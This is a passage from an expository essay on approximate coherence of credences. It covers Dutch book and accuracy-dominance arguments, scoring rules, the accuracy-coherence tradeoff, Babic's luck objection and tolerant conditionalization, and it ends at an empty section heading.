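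The two brackets in the proof of the bound help to separate incoherence from ordinary error. Suppose the propositions have objective chances q, as they might if they concern coins or dice. The agent's expected loss is then

[S₁(c₁ − p₁) + … + Sₙ(cₙ − pₙ)] + [S₁(p₁ − q₁) + … + Sₙ(pₙ − qₙ)].

The first bracket comes from incoherence and cannot exceed ε per unit of total stake. The second comes from the difference between the nearby coherent credences and the chances, and it can be much larger. For example, an agent might have credence 0.9 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.12 that it will land tails. Each is 0.01 above the corresponding coherent credence, 0.89 or 0.11. If the agent pays 0.9 for a one-unit bet on heads, its expected loss is 0.4, with 0.01 due to incoherence and 0.39 due to ordinary error.

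Correcting the incoherence would hardly help this agent. With credences of 0.89 and 0.11, no Dutch book exists against it, but it would still pay 0.89 for a bet worth 0.5. If it spends all its money on heads, it loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Kato makes a similar point about checking predictors: a predictor whose answers are always coherent passes every coherence check, even if its answers are unrelated to what happens. Conversely, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* states that a Dutch book against a predictor does not imply that any of its forecasts is empirically inaccurate.

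A bettor can make a Dutch book knowing only the agent's prices and enough logic to combine them. To profit on average from an agent that is coherent but wrong about the coin, the bettor must also know something about the coin that the agent doesn't.

Even then, an incoherent agent loses nothing unless somebody makes the bets with it. Some defenders of the Dutch book argument have therefore considered forced betting, in which the agent must post prices and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this does not ensure a loss, because the opponent might choose the sides that favour the agent, or might not know a complicated logical truth that the Dutch book requires. The agent can count on losing only if the opponent also wants to win and plays optimally.

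In that situation the agent should post coherent prices, but its credences need not match them. Suppose it must post a price for a formula that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and its opponent knows which. At a price of 0.5, the agent is certain to lose 0.5 per unit of stake. At a price of 0 or 1, it loses nothing if it guesses correctly and the whole stake if it guesses wrongly. The encyclopedia suggests that the agent may be better off posting an extreme price, although an intermediate credence reflects its evidence better. If the guess is no better than a coin toss, the extreme price gives the agent a chance of losing nothing, but its expected loss is still 0.5 per unit of stake.

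### Hájek's mirror image

Alan Hájek objects to Dutch book arguments by pointing out that reversing every bet turns a sure loss into a sure gain. He calls the reversed bets a "Czech Book" and builds a parallel argument on them. Agents can make a sure gain at prices they consider fair if and only if their credences violate the laws of probability. So, by the same reasoning that Dutch book arguments use, one ought to violate those laws.

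The measures of incoherence have the same symmetry. The L∞ distance is also the largest gain per unit of total stake that a generous bettor can guarantee the agent. An agent with credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation is open to a sure loss or a sure gain of 0.1 per unit of total stake. A high score could therefore just as well be read as good news about the sure gain as a warning about the sure loss.

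Hájek's own solution is to have agents accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair. Coherent agents can then make sure gains too. If an agent has credences of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A, and a bettor offers it 0.6 for a bet on each, the agent sells both. It receives 1.2, pays out 1 and earns the same 0.2 as the incoherent agent. But only incoherent agents are open to sure losses. If a set of bets loses money in every world, its total expected gain is negative for a coherent agent, so the agent can't consider every bet in the set fair or favourable.

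This reply restores the difference between coherent and incoherent agents, but it doesn't make losses more likely than gains. If the two sides of every bet were assigned by tossing a coin, the effects of incoherence would average out to zero. Whether losses are more likely depends on the other party's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in a competitive setting, an incoherent agent could make a sure gain only through its opponent's mistake. Someone who trades against professionals should expect to lose. A farmer deciding what to plant is betting against the weather, which doesn't respond to the farmer's betting prices, so incoherence may help or hurt by at most ε per unit of stake.

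The protective margin blocks gains as well as losses. An agent that demands 0.7 for each bet refuses to sell both at 0.6, although selling both would earn it 0.2 for certain. If it added up the bets before deciding, it could reject the Dutch book and accept the Czech book, but it would no longer be treating its credences as prices for the separate bets.

Hájek's symmetry between sure losses and sure gains is not a problem on the reading that the encyclopedia attributes to Ramsey and de Finetti. An agent that values a certain payment of 1 at 1.2 is inconsistent whether it is buying or selling, and a sure loss or a sure gain reveals this equally. But the loss is then only a symptom of the inconsistency, so we can no longer explain why a small inconsistency is better than a large one by saying that it leads to only small losses.

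## Are less incoherent credences more accurate and better guides to action?

Besides setting prices for a hostile bettor, credences represent the world and guide action. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) looks for the benefit of approximate coherence in these two functions. She tries to find something valuable that only coherent agents have in full, and then to show that an incoherent agent can get more of it by becoming less incoherent. For representing the world, the valuable thing is accuracy.

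### Accuracy dominance

Credences are accurate to the extent that they are high in truths and low in falsehoods. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and its proposition's truth value (1 or 0) and adding up the squares, so a lower score is better. If A is true, an agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and the score is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 whether or not A is true. The agent can therefore work out, without any evidence about A, that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate. Philosophers say that one set of credences accuracy-dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world.

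The gap of 0.02 is the squared L2 distance from the agent's credences to coherence. To see why, note that the Brier score in a world is the squared straight-line distance from the credences to that world. Let c be the agent's credences and c* the nearest coherent point. The proof of de Finetti's theorem relied on the fact that no world lies further than c* in the direction of the arrow from c* to c. The angle at c* between this arrow and the line to any world w is therefore at least a right angle, so by Pythagoras

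|c − w|² ≥ |c − c*|² + |c* − w|².

Moving to c* thus improves the Brier score in every world by at least the squared distance to coherence.

Coherent credences are never dominated, meaning that no alternative scores better in every world. If a coherent agent has credence p in a proposition, it expects a credence of x to receive a Brier penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when x = p. The agent therefore expects its own credences to score best. If an alternative scored better in every world, the agent would have to expect it to score better too, so no such alternative exists.

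A penalty with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule, and some plausible penalties lack it. If we added up the gaps without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1 in either world, and so would 0.5 and 0.5, so neither pair would dominate the other. On a partition of three cells, an agent with credence 0 in every cell would score 1 whichever cell was true, while a coherent agent with credence 1/3 in each would score 4/3, so the incoherent agent would dominate the coherent one.

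De Finetti used the Brier score as a second test of coherence. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that an agent in the betting game might set its prices by guessing the opponent's opinions. The Brier score involves no opponent, and the agent minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its real credences. Later researchers extended his argument to every continuous strictly proper rule. Schervish and colleagues show that if a rule is not continuous, there may be no coherent set of credences that dominates an incoherent one. But under mild conditions, a random choice among several sets of credences still has a better average score than the incoherent set in every world.

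### Going part of the way

Few agents can become fully coherent. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that going part of the way also helps. Suppose an agent moves its credences in a straight line from c towards the nearest coherent point c*, and stops at

(1 − λ)c + λc*, with λ greater than 0 and at most 1.

The agent is then less incoherent, and more accurate in every world. The theorem holds for any continuous, strictly proper, convex scoring rule that adds up the penalties for single credences. A convex rule never penalizes a credence halfway between two others by more than the average of their penalties. In any world, the total penalty at the stopping point is therefore at most a weighted average of the penalties at c and c*. Since c* has a lower penalty than c, so does the stopping point.

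"Nearest" here means having the smallest divergence, using the divergence that matches the scoring rule. The divergence between c and a coherent point p is how much worse c scores than p, on average, according to p. For the Brier score, this is the squared L2 distance. For the logarithmic score, it is the KL divergence. The logarithmic score penalizes a credence of x by −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 therefore scores 1.427 in either world. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 1.386, and the difference of 0.041 is the agent's KL divergence from coherence.

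The first steps toward coherence improve accuracy the most. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 have a Brier score of 0.505, so an agent that starts at 0.6 and 0.6 and moves halfway gains 0.015 of the available 0.02. In general, moving halfway to the closest coherent credences lowers the Brier score by at least three quarters of the squared distance to them, in every world. As Konek explains, Staffel answers the worry that agents might benefit only from full coherence by pointing out that the benefit grows as they approach it.

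### More accurate and harder to exploit

An agent might want to reduce its exposure to Dutch books as well as improve its accuracy, and the best path toward coherence for one purpose could have been a poor path for the other. De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that at least one path serves both purposes.

Reducing the guaranteed loss is the easier part, because an agent does so by moving its credences c in a straight line towards any coherent credences q. Let p be the coherent point nearest to c under some norm. Once the agent has moved a fraction λ of the way to q, its new credences are (1 − λ)c + λq. The point (1 − λ)p + λq is coherent, because it is an average of coherent points, and it differs from the new credences by (1 − λ)(c − p). The distance to coherence is therefore at most 1 − λ times its old value, and so is the largest guaranteed loss under the corresponding limit on the stakes.

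The direction in which an agent's credences move matters much more for accuracy than for guaranteed loss. An agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A is equally close, under the L1 norm, to the coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 and to 0.5 and 0.5. But if A is false, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.72, which makes the agent less accurate. To be sure of both improving accuracy and reducing the guaranteed loss, the agent should move toward the coherent credences that are closest under the divergence that matches a convex scoring rule.

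A path to coherence can reduce the guaranteed loss without being the shortest one. For the earlier agent, with credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B, 0.3 in "A and B", and 0.2 in "exactly one of A and B", the smallest L1 repair is a single change of 0.1, while the smallest L2 repair makes changes that add up to 0.143. Yet halfway along the L2 path, the L1 distance to coherence has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05.

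De Bona and Staffel suggest using mismatches between measures of incoherence and inaccuracy as arguments against one or the other. One can argue this way against the L1 distance, since it counts (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) as equally good repairs, though only the second is sure to improve accuracy. Someone who values coherence for the sake of accuracy has a reason to prefer squared distance or the KL divergence to the measure that Staffel favours for Dutch books.

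### Comparing two agents

The theorems concern one agent moving along a particular path. They don't imply that, of any two agents, the less incoherent one is more accurate.

| Credences in A and not-A | Squared distance to coherence | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
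| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9, 0.15 | 0.00125 | 0.0325 | 1.5325 |

An agent with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.15 in not-A is much less incoherent than one with 0.6 in each. The less incoherent agent is much more accurate if A is true, but much less accurate if A is false. It has the better expected Brier score only if the chance of A is above 0.675.

Dominance is hard to achieve. Coherent credences score better than 0.6 and 0.6 in both worlds only if they give A a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. Any other coherent credences score worse in one of the two worlds, however well they fit the evidence.

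If one agent's credences dominate another's, the first agent is less incoherent by the matching divergence. Let p be the coherent point nearest to the dominated credences. The dominating credences score better in every world, so their expected score under p is also better. They are therefore closer to p, and hence to coherence. However, reducing incoherence does not always improve accuracy. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or language models with more coherent credences are usually more accurate.

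### Incoherence as wasted accuracy

Comparing two agents' incoherence is informative about their accuracy even when neither dominates the other. An agent's distance to coherence, under the divergence that matches a scoring rule, is the largest gain in accuracy it could guarantee by changing its credences. That guaranteed gain is 0.02 for the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and only 0.00125 for the agent with 0.9 and 0.15.

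The Pythagorean argument showed that, under the Brier score, moving from c to the nearest coherent point c* improves the score in every world by at least the divergence between them. No other move guarantees a larger gain. When expectations are calculated with c*, c* itself has the best expected score, and its expected advantage over c is exactly the divergence. Any other replacement has a smaller expected advantage, and its guaranteed gain can't exceed that advantage. The result holds for every continuous, additive, strictly proper scoring rule and doesn't require convexity.

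For a proposition A and its negation, the Brier score splits into two parts. The coherent point nearest to the agent's credences of (0.9, 0.15) is (0.875, 0.125), which scores 0.03125 if A is true and 1.53125 if it is false. The agent's scores are each 0.00125 higher. That difference is due to incoherence, and the rest is what a coherent agent with nearly the same opinions would have scored. The agent's expected losses on bets divided in the same way, into a part due to incoherence and a part due to ordinary error.

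To conclude that the less incoherent agent is better, we need a further principle, called Graded Accuracy Dominance: an agent is in some sense epistemically better if it forgoes less guaranteed accuracy. An analogy with money gives the principle some support. Suppose people can choose a fixed 10, a fixed 100, or one of two gambles on the same coin toss. The first gamble pays 0 on tails and 200 on heads, and the second pays 1 more either way. Someone who takes the fixed 10 forgoes a certain gain of 90, while someone who takes the first gamble forgoes a certain gain of only 1. The person who takes the 10 seems to have chosen worse, though they will end up with more money than the other if the coin lands tails.

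This is an appeal to intuition, and nobody has produced a conclusive argument for the principle. It is more plausible if it compares agents only by how much accuracy they waste. An agent who wastes little may still have terrible opinions, just as the second person in the example may have picked a gamble with very poor odds. On this reading, the principle supports every comparison of incoherence under the matching divergence, but no conclusions about which agent to trust.

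### Do fewer Dutch books mean better decisions?

Staffel measures the practical effects of incoherence by exposure to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, she argues that more coherent credences guide action better because they lead to fewer of these losses. Konek objects that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so immune to Dutch books, but the forecaster will make much better decisions.

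In his main example, which comes from the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, yet he has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving towards them is sure to improve his accuracy. But he obviously ought to correct his credence in tails and leave his credence in heads alone. The philosopher James Joyce points out that we can say 0.5 and 0.5 are better than Joshua's credences in every world without recommending them.

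Konek then gives Joshua a decision. Option F pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. Option G loses him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the real chances, G has an expected payoff of 4.6 and F of 3.8. More generally, G is better if the probability of heads is below a third. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he chooses G. If he decides by his credence in tails, he acts as though heads had a probability of 0.8 and chooses F. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would remove every Dutch book against him, but he would then choose F, the worse option, whichever credence he used.

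Suppose Joshua goes only halfway towards coherence. Going halfway to (0.5, 0.5) gives him credences of (0.35, 0.35), and going halfway to (0.2, 0.8) gives him (0.2, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 0.7, so both have a neutral/sum rate of 0.15, but their expected Brier scores are 0.545 and 0.41. Incoherence contributes 0.045 to each score. Ordinary error contributes the rest, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.365 for the second. The second pair has less ordinary error because its nearest coherent point, (0.35, 0.65), is closer to the real chances than the first pair's, (0.5, 0.5).

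Konek grants that Staffel offers a way of evaluating credences, not general advice about how to change them. Staffel thinks moving to the nearest coherent point is reasonable for someone who has no evidence favouring another direction, but Joshua has such evidence. Still, the example shows that an agent can reduce its exposure to Dutch books and make worse decisions as a result, so that exposure can't serve as a measure of how good the agent's decisions are.

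### Decisions at prices nobody chose

Konek proposes to fix this problem by directly measuring how much utility an agent can expect to lose by acting on its credences. He builds on work by Mark Schervish, Benjamin Levinstein and Richard Pettigrew.

Bets at random prices show how the measure works. Suppose an agent with credence x in a proposition may buy a bet that pays 1 if it is true, at a price t that doesn't depend on the agent's credences. The agent buys if t is below x. If the proposition is true, the agent misses a gain of 1 − t whenever the price is above x. If it is false, the agent loses t whenever the price is below x. When every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average shortfall from the best choice is

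- (1 − x)²/2 if the proposition is true, and
- x²/2 if it is false.

This is half the Brier score. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A that faces one such bet on each falls short by 0.26 on average, whether or not A is true. With credences of 0.5, the average shortfall would be 0.25.

The incoherent agent is therefore sure to do worse on average, even though nobody is trying to exploit it. Hájek's objection that reversing the bets would turn the loss into a gain doesn't apply here, because the agent decides whether to buy. The squared distance to coherence has no betting interpretation under a fixed limit on the stakes, but here it is twice the average amount that the agent could be certain of saving by changing its credences.

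Every choice between two options that depends on one proposition has a threshold, like the price of a bet, at which the better option changes. In Joshua's decision it was a third. Konek averages the shortfall over all such decisions, weighted by how likely the agent is to face each, and proves that the result is always a strictly proper scoring rule. If the weight on each threshold t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1, the average is the logarithmic score. Incoherent credences are therefore dominated as guides to action, just as they are in accuracy.

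The weights have to reflect the decisions an agent is likely to face. Konek considers letting them reflect the decisions the agent cares about most, but rejects this as wishful thinking, because it may never face those decisions.

Accuracy and guidance may now require different scoring rules. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A, and slightly lowers both. To improve its Brier score in both worlds, it must lower its credence in not-A by between 0.5 and 1.125 times as much as it lowers its credence in A. The range is 0.89 to 2 for the logarithmic score, and 0.38 to 0.85 for the spherical score, which is also strictly proper but isn't convex. The Brier range overlaps each of the other two, but those two don't overlap. So if we measure the agent's accuracy by the spherical score and its guidance by the logarithmic score, no small change is sure to improve both.

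Konek therefore assumes that the two rules are "sufficiently similar", and gives an exact condition for a shared direction of improvement to exist. He doesn't claim to have a proper defence of this assumption. The weights for guidance depend on which decisions are likely, and it is unclear why the right measure of accuracy should depend on anything similar. His proof also covers only a single proposition and its negation, and only choices between two options. But his assumption replaces Staffel's controversial requirement of convexity, so his version covers some cases that hers doesn't, such as measuring accuracy by the spherical score and guidance by the Brier score.

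### When coherence costs accuracy

A dominance theorem compares finished sets of credences and ignores the thinking that produced them. A thinker with limited cognitive resources may also have to choose between ways of thinking, and David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that the more accurate ways are often less coherent.

One of his examples starts from a simple rule for judging which of two cities is larger. The judge goes through a list of cues, such as having an airport or being a national capital, beginning with the most reliable, and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. This rule never produces circular judgments, but a single misleading cue can decide the matter. A natural improvement is to keep a tally and stop only when one city is ahead by two cues. Suppose three cities have these values:

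| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing A and B, the judge finds B ahead after two cues, but A wins the next three, so the judge concludes that A is larger. Comparing B and C, the judge finds that C wins the first cue but B wins the next three, and concludes that B is larger. Comparing C and A, the judge stops after C wins the first two cues and concludes that C is larger. These judgments form a cycle, so at least one must be wrong. But a consistent ranking can be wrong about all three pairs, so a rule that sometimes produces cycles may still lead to fewer mistakes overall than one that never does.

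Using several methods can have the same effect. Thorstad imagines a shopper who buys cereal for an aunt. She thinks carefully about the aunt's preferences once, relies on memory for some time, and then thinks carefully again. While she was relying on memory, the aunt's usual brand was shrinking and becoming more expensive, so her judgment changes from one week to the next, although neither the cereals nor the aunt's tastes changed that week. A shopper who used one crude rule every time would be more consistent, but might go on buying the wrong cereal. One could object that the shopper who switches methods has only changed her mind, which isn't incoherent. Thorstad replies that she has acquired no relevant new evidence and also believes that the aunt's preference didn't change between the two weeks.

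He finds some support in research on animals. Psychologists have documented incoherent choices mostly in people and in relatively sophisticated animals, such as apes and starlings, and have found no credible cases in plants. He suggests that complex thinking creates opportunities for incoherence, and that complex thinkers accept this for the sake of greater accuracy.

These examples show how a better method can be less coherent, but they are weaker evidence than a theorem because they don't measure how often this happens or how much accuracy is at stake. They also concern yes-or-no judgments and choices, and none includes a calculation of distance to coherence. Still, Thorstad claims only that the tradeoff is common, and he is right that the dominance theorems can't rule it out. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that even the standard Bayesian method of learning from evidence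 can make an incoherent agent more incoherent.

Thorstad describes three replies that a defender of coherence could make. The first is that rationality requires coherence only in a narrow sense of "rationality", which may differ from what an agent ought to do all things considered. This concedes that an agent might be right to remain incoherent. The second is that agents ought to pursue coherence no matter what they lose by it, but then it is hard to say why anyone should want to be rational when that makes them less accurate. The third and most promising reply is that rationality involves both coherence and accuracy, and that an agent must balance them. Its defenders would need to explain how much accuracy an agent should give up for a given gain in coherence, and why it should give up any at all.

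If coherence is valuable only as a means to accuracy, an agent doesn't need to balance the two. It can choose the method it expects to be most accurate, even if that method is somewhat incoherent, and then move the resulting credences towards the nearest coherent point. By De Bona and Staffel's theorem, this second step is sure to improve accuracy, provided that the agent can find the right direction and doesn't put effort into it that would be better used to gather evidence.

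## How can an incoherent agent take on new bets and evidence without getting worse?

An agent that can't repair its incoherent credences still has to price new bets and respond to new evidence. The usual rules for both tasks assume that the agent starts with coherent credences. An incoherent agent can aim for the more modest goal of not increasing the guaranteed loss it already risks.

### Pricing a new contract

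Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in each cell of a three-cell partition, which gives it a rate of one ninth under bettor's escrow/sum. The agent must price a contract that pays 0, 10 or 20, depending on which cell is true. A general result from Schervish and colleagues implies that any price from 9 to 11 leaves the rate at one ninth.

At a price of 12, the bettor sells the agent the contract and buys two bets from the agent, one that pays 10 on the second cell and one that pays 20 on the third. The bettor pays 9 for these bets, which cancel the contract's payoffs, so the agent loses 3 in every world. The bettor deposits 8 for the contract and 9 for the bets, so the rate is 3/17, or 0.176. At a price of 11, the agent loses 2 on deposits of 18, and the rate is one ninth again. The lower limit works the same way. At a price of 8, the bettor buys the contract and bets that pay 20 on the first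 cell and 10 on the second. The bettor spends 17 and collects 20 in every world, so the rate is again 3/17.

The limits of 9 and 11 also correspond to two ways of assigning the 0.1 missing from the agent's credences, which add up to only 0.9. The contract's payoffs, weighted by those credences, add up to 9. Giving the missing 0.1 to the cell that pays nothing leaves the total at 9, and giving it to the cell that pays 20 raises the total to 11. Every price in between corresponds to some way of dividing the 0.1 among the cells.

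Statisticians call the resulting set of probability functions an epsilon-contamination model. It contains every mixture (1 − ε)p* + εq, where p* is a fixed probability function and q can be any probability function. In the example, p* gives each cell a probability of 1/3 and ε is 0.1. The agent's credences of 0.3 are the model's lowest probabilities for the cells, and 9 and 11 are its lowest and highest expected values for the contract. The agent can therefore price new contracts as though its credences were lower bounds and it had not yet decided how to distribute the remaining probability.

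The range depends on the normalization. Under agent's escrow/sum, Schervish and colleagues' formula allows only prices from 9.5 to 10.5. If the agent's credences are too high instead, at 0.4 in each cell, the weighted payoffs sum to 12 and the same normalization allows prices from 8 to 12. The agent can subtract the excess of 0.2 from the cell that pays 20, the cell that pays nothing, or some combination of cells.

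The result also covers conditional bets. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.3 must price a bet on the second cell that is called off if the first cell is true. Any price from 3/7 to 4/7 is safe under bettor's escrow/sum. A coherent agent would divide its credence in the second cell by its total credence in the second and third, which here gives 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Schervish and colleagues show that this answer always lies in the safe range when the credences add up to less than 1.

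Under the L1 measure, an agent can always add a credence without becoming more incoherent, as De Bona and Staffel explain. It finds a coherent assignment as near as possible to its present credences and copies the new value from there. But the resulting credence isn't always sensible. The agent with credences of 0.6 in "A and B" and 0.5 in "A but not B" raised its L1 distance from 0.1 to 0.3 by adding a credence of 0.8 in A. In every nearest coherent assignment, the first two credences add up to 1, so only a credence of 1 in A would have kept the distance at 0.1. The agent would have had to become certain of A merely because its first two credences added up to more than 1.

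### How learning magnifies a small error

Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. If an agent becomes certain of B and learns nothing else, its new credence in A should be its old credence in "A and B" divided by its old credence in B. An agent that follows this rule mechanically can turn a tiny incoherence into a large one.

Suppose an agent has credences of 0.01 in B, 0.009 in "A and B", and 0.005 in "not-A and B". The last two should add up to the first, but their sum is 0.004 too high. The agent could correct this by moving each credence by about 0.0013, which is its L∞ distance from coherence. It then learns B and divides the last two credences by 0.01, which gives 0.9 in A and 0.5 in not-A. Its L∞ distance from coherence is now 0.2, 150 times as large. The division accounts for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 1.5 arises because the agent is now certain of B, so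 it can spread the correction over two credences rather than three.

The L1 distance grows from 0.004 to 0.4 when the agent learns B. It was small before because the agent thought it had only a 0.01 chance of learning B, and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. A measure taken before the evidence arrives weights each error by the probability that the error will matter, so the less likely the agent thought the evidence was, the more incoherent it can become on receiving it.

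### Babic's argument from luck

Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that this kind of change makes it misleading to rank incoherent agents. He proposes a principle called comparative consistency. If one agent is less incoherent than another, and both respond properly to the same evidence, the first should not end up more incoherent than the second, whatever that evidence is. Otherwise our judgment of who is more rational would depend on luck.

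His example concerns a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing tails. Two agents each spread credence over the possible values of θ, and a coherent agent's total credence would be 1. After a toss, each agent multiplies its credence in every value of θ by the probability of the observed result given that value, and doesn't rescale its credences afterwards.

| Total credence | Agent with credences 1/(1 − θ) | Agent with credences 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) |
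|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

Before the toss, the agent whose total is infinite is much more incoherent than the other, and it remains so if the coin lands tails. But if the coin lands heads, that agent becomes perfectly coherent, and therefore more coherent than the other, although neither agent did anything to deserve the change.

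The obvious objection is that the agents should have rescaled their credences to add up to 1, as Bayesian statisticians normally do. Under the rule in the example, even a coherent agent who considered all values of θ equally likely would have credences totaling only 0.5 after one toss. Babic replies that rescaling removes the incoherence that a graded measure is supposed to detect. If agents rescale at every update, all that matters is whether their credences can be rescaled at all. Credences with an infinite total can't be rescaled, and he points out that statisticians often start from such credences. For example, someone who considers all values of the log odds of tails equally likely is committed to credences in θ whose total is infinite.

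The reversal doesn't need infinite totals. Let two agents have credences of 0.01 in B and 0.99 in not-B, and suppose that each makes one mistake about how A combines with them:

| | Error about B | Error about not-B |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in "A and B", "not-A and B" | 0.009, 0.005 | 0.005, 0.005 |
| Credences in "A and not-B", "not-A and not-B" | 0.5, 0.49 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| L1 distance at the start | 0.004 | 0.01 |
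| L1 distance after learning B | 0.4 | 0 |
| L1 distance after learning not-B | 0 | 0.0101 |

The agent with the error about B starts out less incoherent than the other agent, and remains so if it learns not-B. If it learns B, it becomes far more incoherent than the other agent.

These numbers also suggest a reason to doubt comparative consistency. If we weight each agent's later distances by its credences in B and not-B, they average 0.004 and 0.01, the same as the distances at the start. The agent that started with the lower distance therefore has the lower average later, but it needn't have the lower distance in every case. Since the agents made their mistakes in different places, it isn't surprising that the evidence determines whose mistake matters. Babic is still right that a low measurement now doesn't guarantee a low one later.

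He concludes only that approximate coherence serves accuracy, and says he finds the Dutch book defence compelling. He ends by asking what updating rule an incoherent agent should follow, if not the ordinary Bayesian one.

### Tolerant conditionalization

De Bona and Staffel answer this question by extending an argument for conditionalization that philosophers usually credit to David Lewis. The argument relies on a Dutch strategy, a Dutch book whose bets may come at different times, with later bets depending on what the agent has learned.

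In their example, a coherent agent has credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", and 0.8 in B. It will soon learn whether B is true. Conditionalization would give it a credence of 0.5 in A after learning B, but it plans to adopt 0.4. The bettor, who knows the plan, proceeds as follows:

- Before the agent learns anything, the bettor sells it a one-unit bet on "A and B" for 0.4 and a bet that pays 0.4 if B is false for 0.08.
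- If B is false, the agent gets back 0.4 of the 0.48 it spent, and the betting ends.
- If B is true, the bettor buys a one-unit bet on A from the agent for 0.4. This bet cancels the one on "A and B", so the agent again gets back 0.4 of its 0.48.

The agent loses 0.08 in every case. An agent that plans to conditionalize, and is otherwise coherent, isn't open to any such strategy.

An agent with incoherent credences faces a sure loss whatever it plans, so the argument in this form doesn't show which plan it should adopt. De Bona and Staffel therefore compare the sizes of the losses. They limit every stake to 1 and calculate the largest loss a bettor can guarantee, first using the agent's credences alone and then using its plans as well. They call the increase plan incoherence. An agent satisfies tolerant conditionalization if its plan incoherence is zero.

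The only new step in calculating the loss is to treat a plan to have credence 0.4 in A after learning B as a conditional credence of 0.4 in A given B. This works because a bet that the parties make later, and only if the agent learns B, has the same effect as a bet they make now and cancel if B is false. Potyka's L1 measure for conditional credences then gives the loss.

Suppose Jane and Clara both have credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. Their L1 distance from coherence is 0.1, because the first two credences add up to 0.8 instead of 0.9. The smallest repair adds a total of 0.1 to those two credences, split between them in any way, so the repaired credence in "A and B" can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5. Dividing by the 0.9 credence in B gives a credence in A given B of between 4/9 and 5/9. Jane plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 in A if she learns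 B, which is within this range and adds nothing to her possible loss, but Clara plans to adopt 0.3, which is outside it and raises her possible loss from 0.1 to 0.23.

A plan passes the test exactly when it conditionalizes some coherent assignment that is as close as possible to the agent's credences. For a coherent agent, the closest assignment is its own, so tolerant conditionalization reduces to the ordinary rule. An incoherent agent may have several acceptable plans, but following any of them will make it coherent. For example, Jane could plan to have credence 4/9 in A or in not-A, but not in both, because no single coherent assignment gives both.

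Suppose the agent has credences of 0.01 in B, 0.009 in "A and B" and 0.005 in "not-A and B". After it learns B, any credence in A from 0.5 to 0.9 is acceptable, provided that its credences in A and not-A sum to 1. This range is safe but not very informative, because it is 0.4 wide, as large as the L1 distance that mechanical division would have produced.

Dividing the old credences, as a coherent agent would, can also give an answer outside the acceptable range. If Jane's credence in not-B were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the smallest repair would be to lower her credence in B from 0.9 to 0.8. The only acceptable plan would then be 0.5, but dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives 4/9. Adopting 4/9 would add 0.044 to her possible loss.

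De Bona and Staffel consider tolerant conditionalization a cautious policy for agents who have no idea where their incoherence comes from, not a requirement of rationality. Someone who discovers the mistake should correct it, even if the resulting plan fails the test. They also allow other measures of incoherence in place of L1. With squared distance, the matching version selects a plan that the agent could keep while changing its present credences to ones that are more accurate in every world. For Jane's credences in "A and B", "not-A and B" and not-B alone, the nearest coherent assignment under squared distance is about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. The acceptable range then shrinks to a single value, 0.5. When the original credences concern a partition, as these do, at least one plan always passes both the L1 test and the accuracy test.

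### Does this answer Babic?

If two agents follow plans that satisfy tolerant conditionalization, both will be coherent after learning, whatever they learn. Neither is then more incoherent than the other, so Babic's principle holds. But it holds because the update removes all the incoherence, which is what he objected to about rescaling.

De Bona and Staffel have a better reply: their measure applies to the plan, not its result. Clara's plan incoherence is 0.13 before she learns anything, and a coin toss can't change it because it already covers both the case where she learns B and the case where she doesn't. Babic's principle compares agents after the evidence has arrived, but he also recommends judging agents by what they could do with the information they had, and plan incoherence fits that recommendation well.

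The reply is limited because real agents will often fail the test or fail to follow their plans, and their incoherence after learning will still depend partly on luck. De Bona and Staffel's method also covers only finite lists of credences between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to an agent whose total credence is infinite.

### When today's predictions differ from tomorrow's

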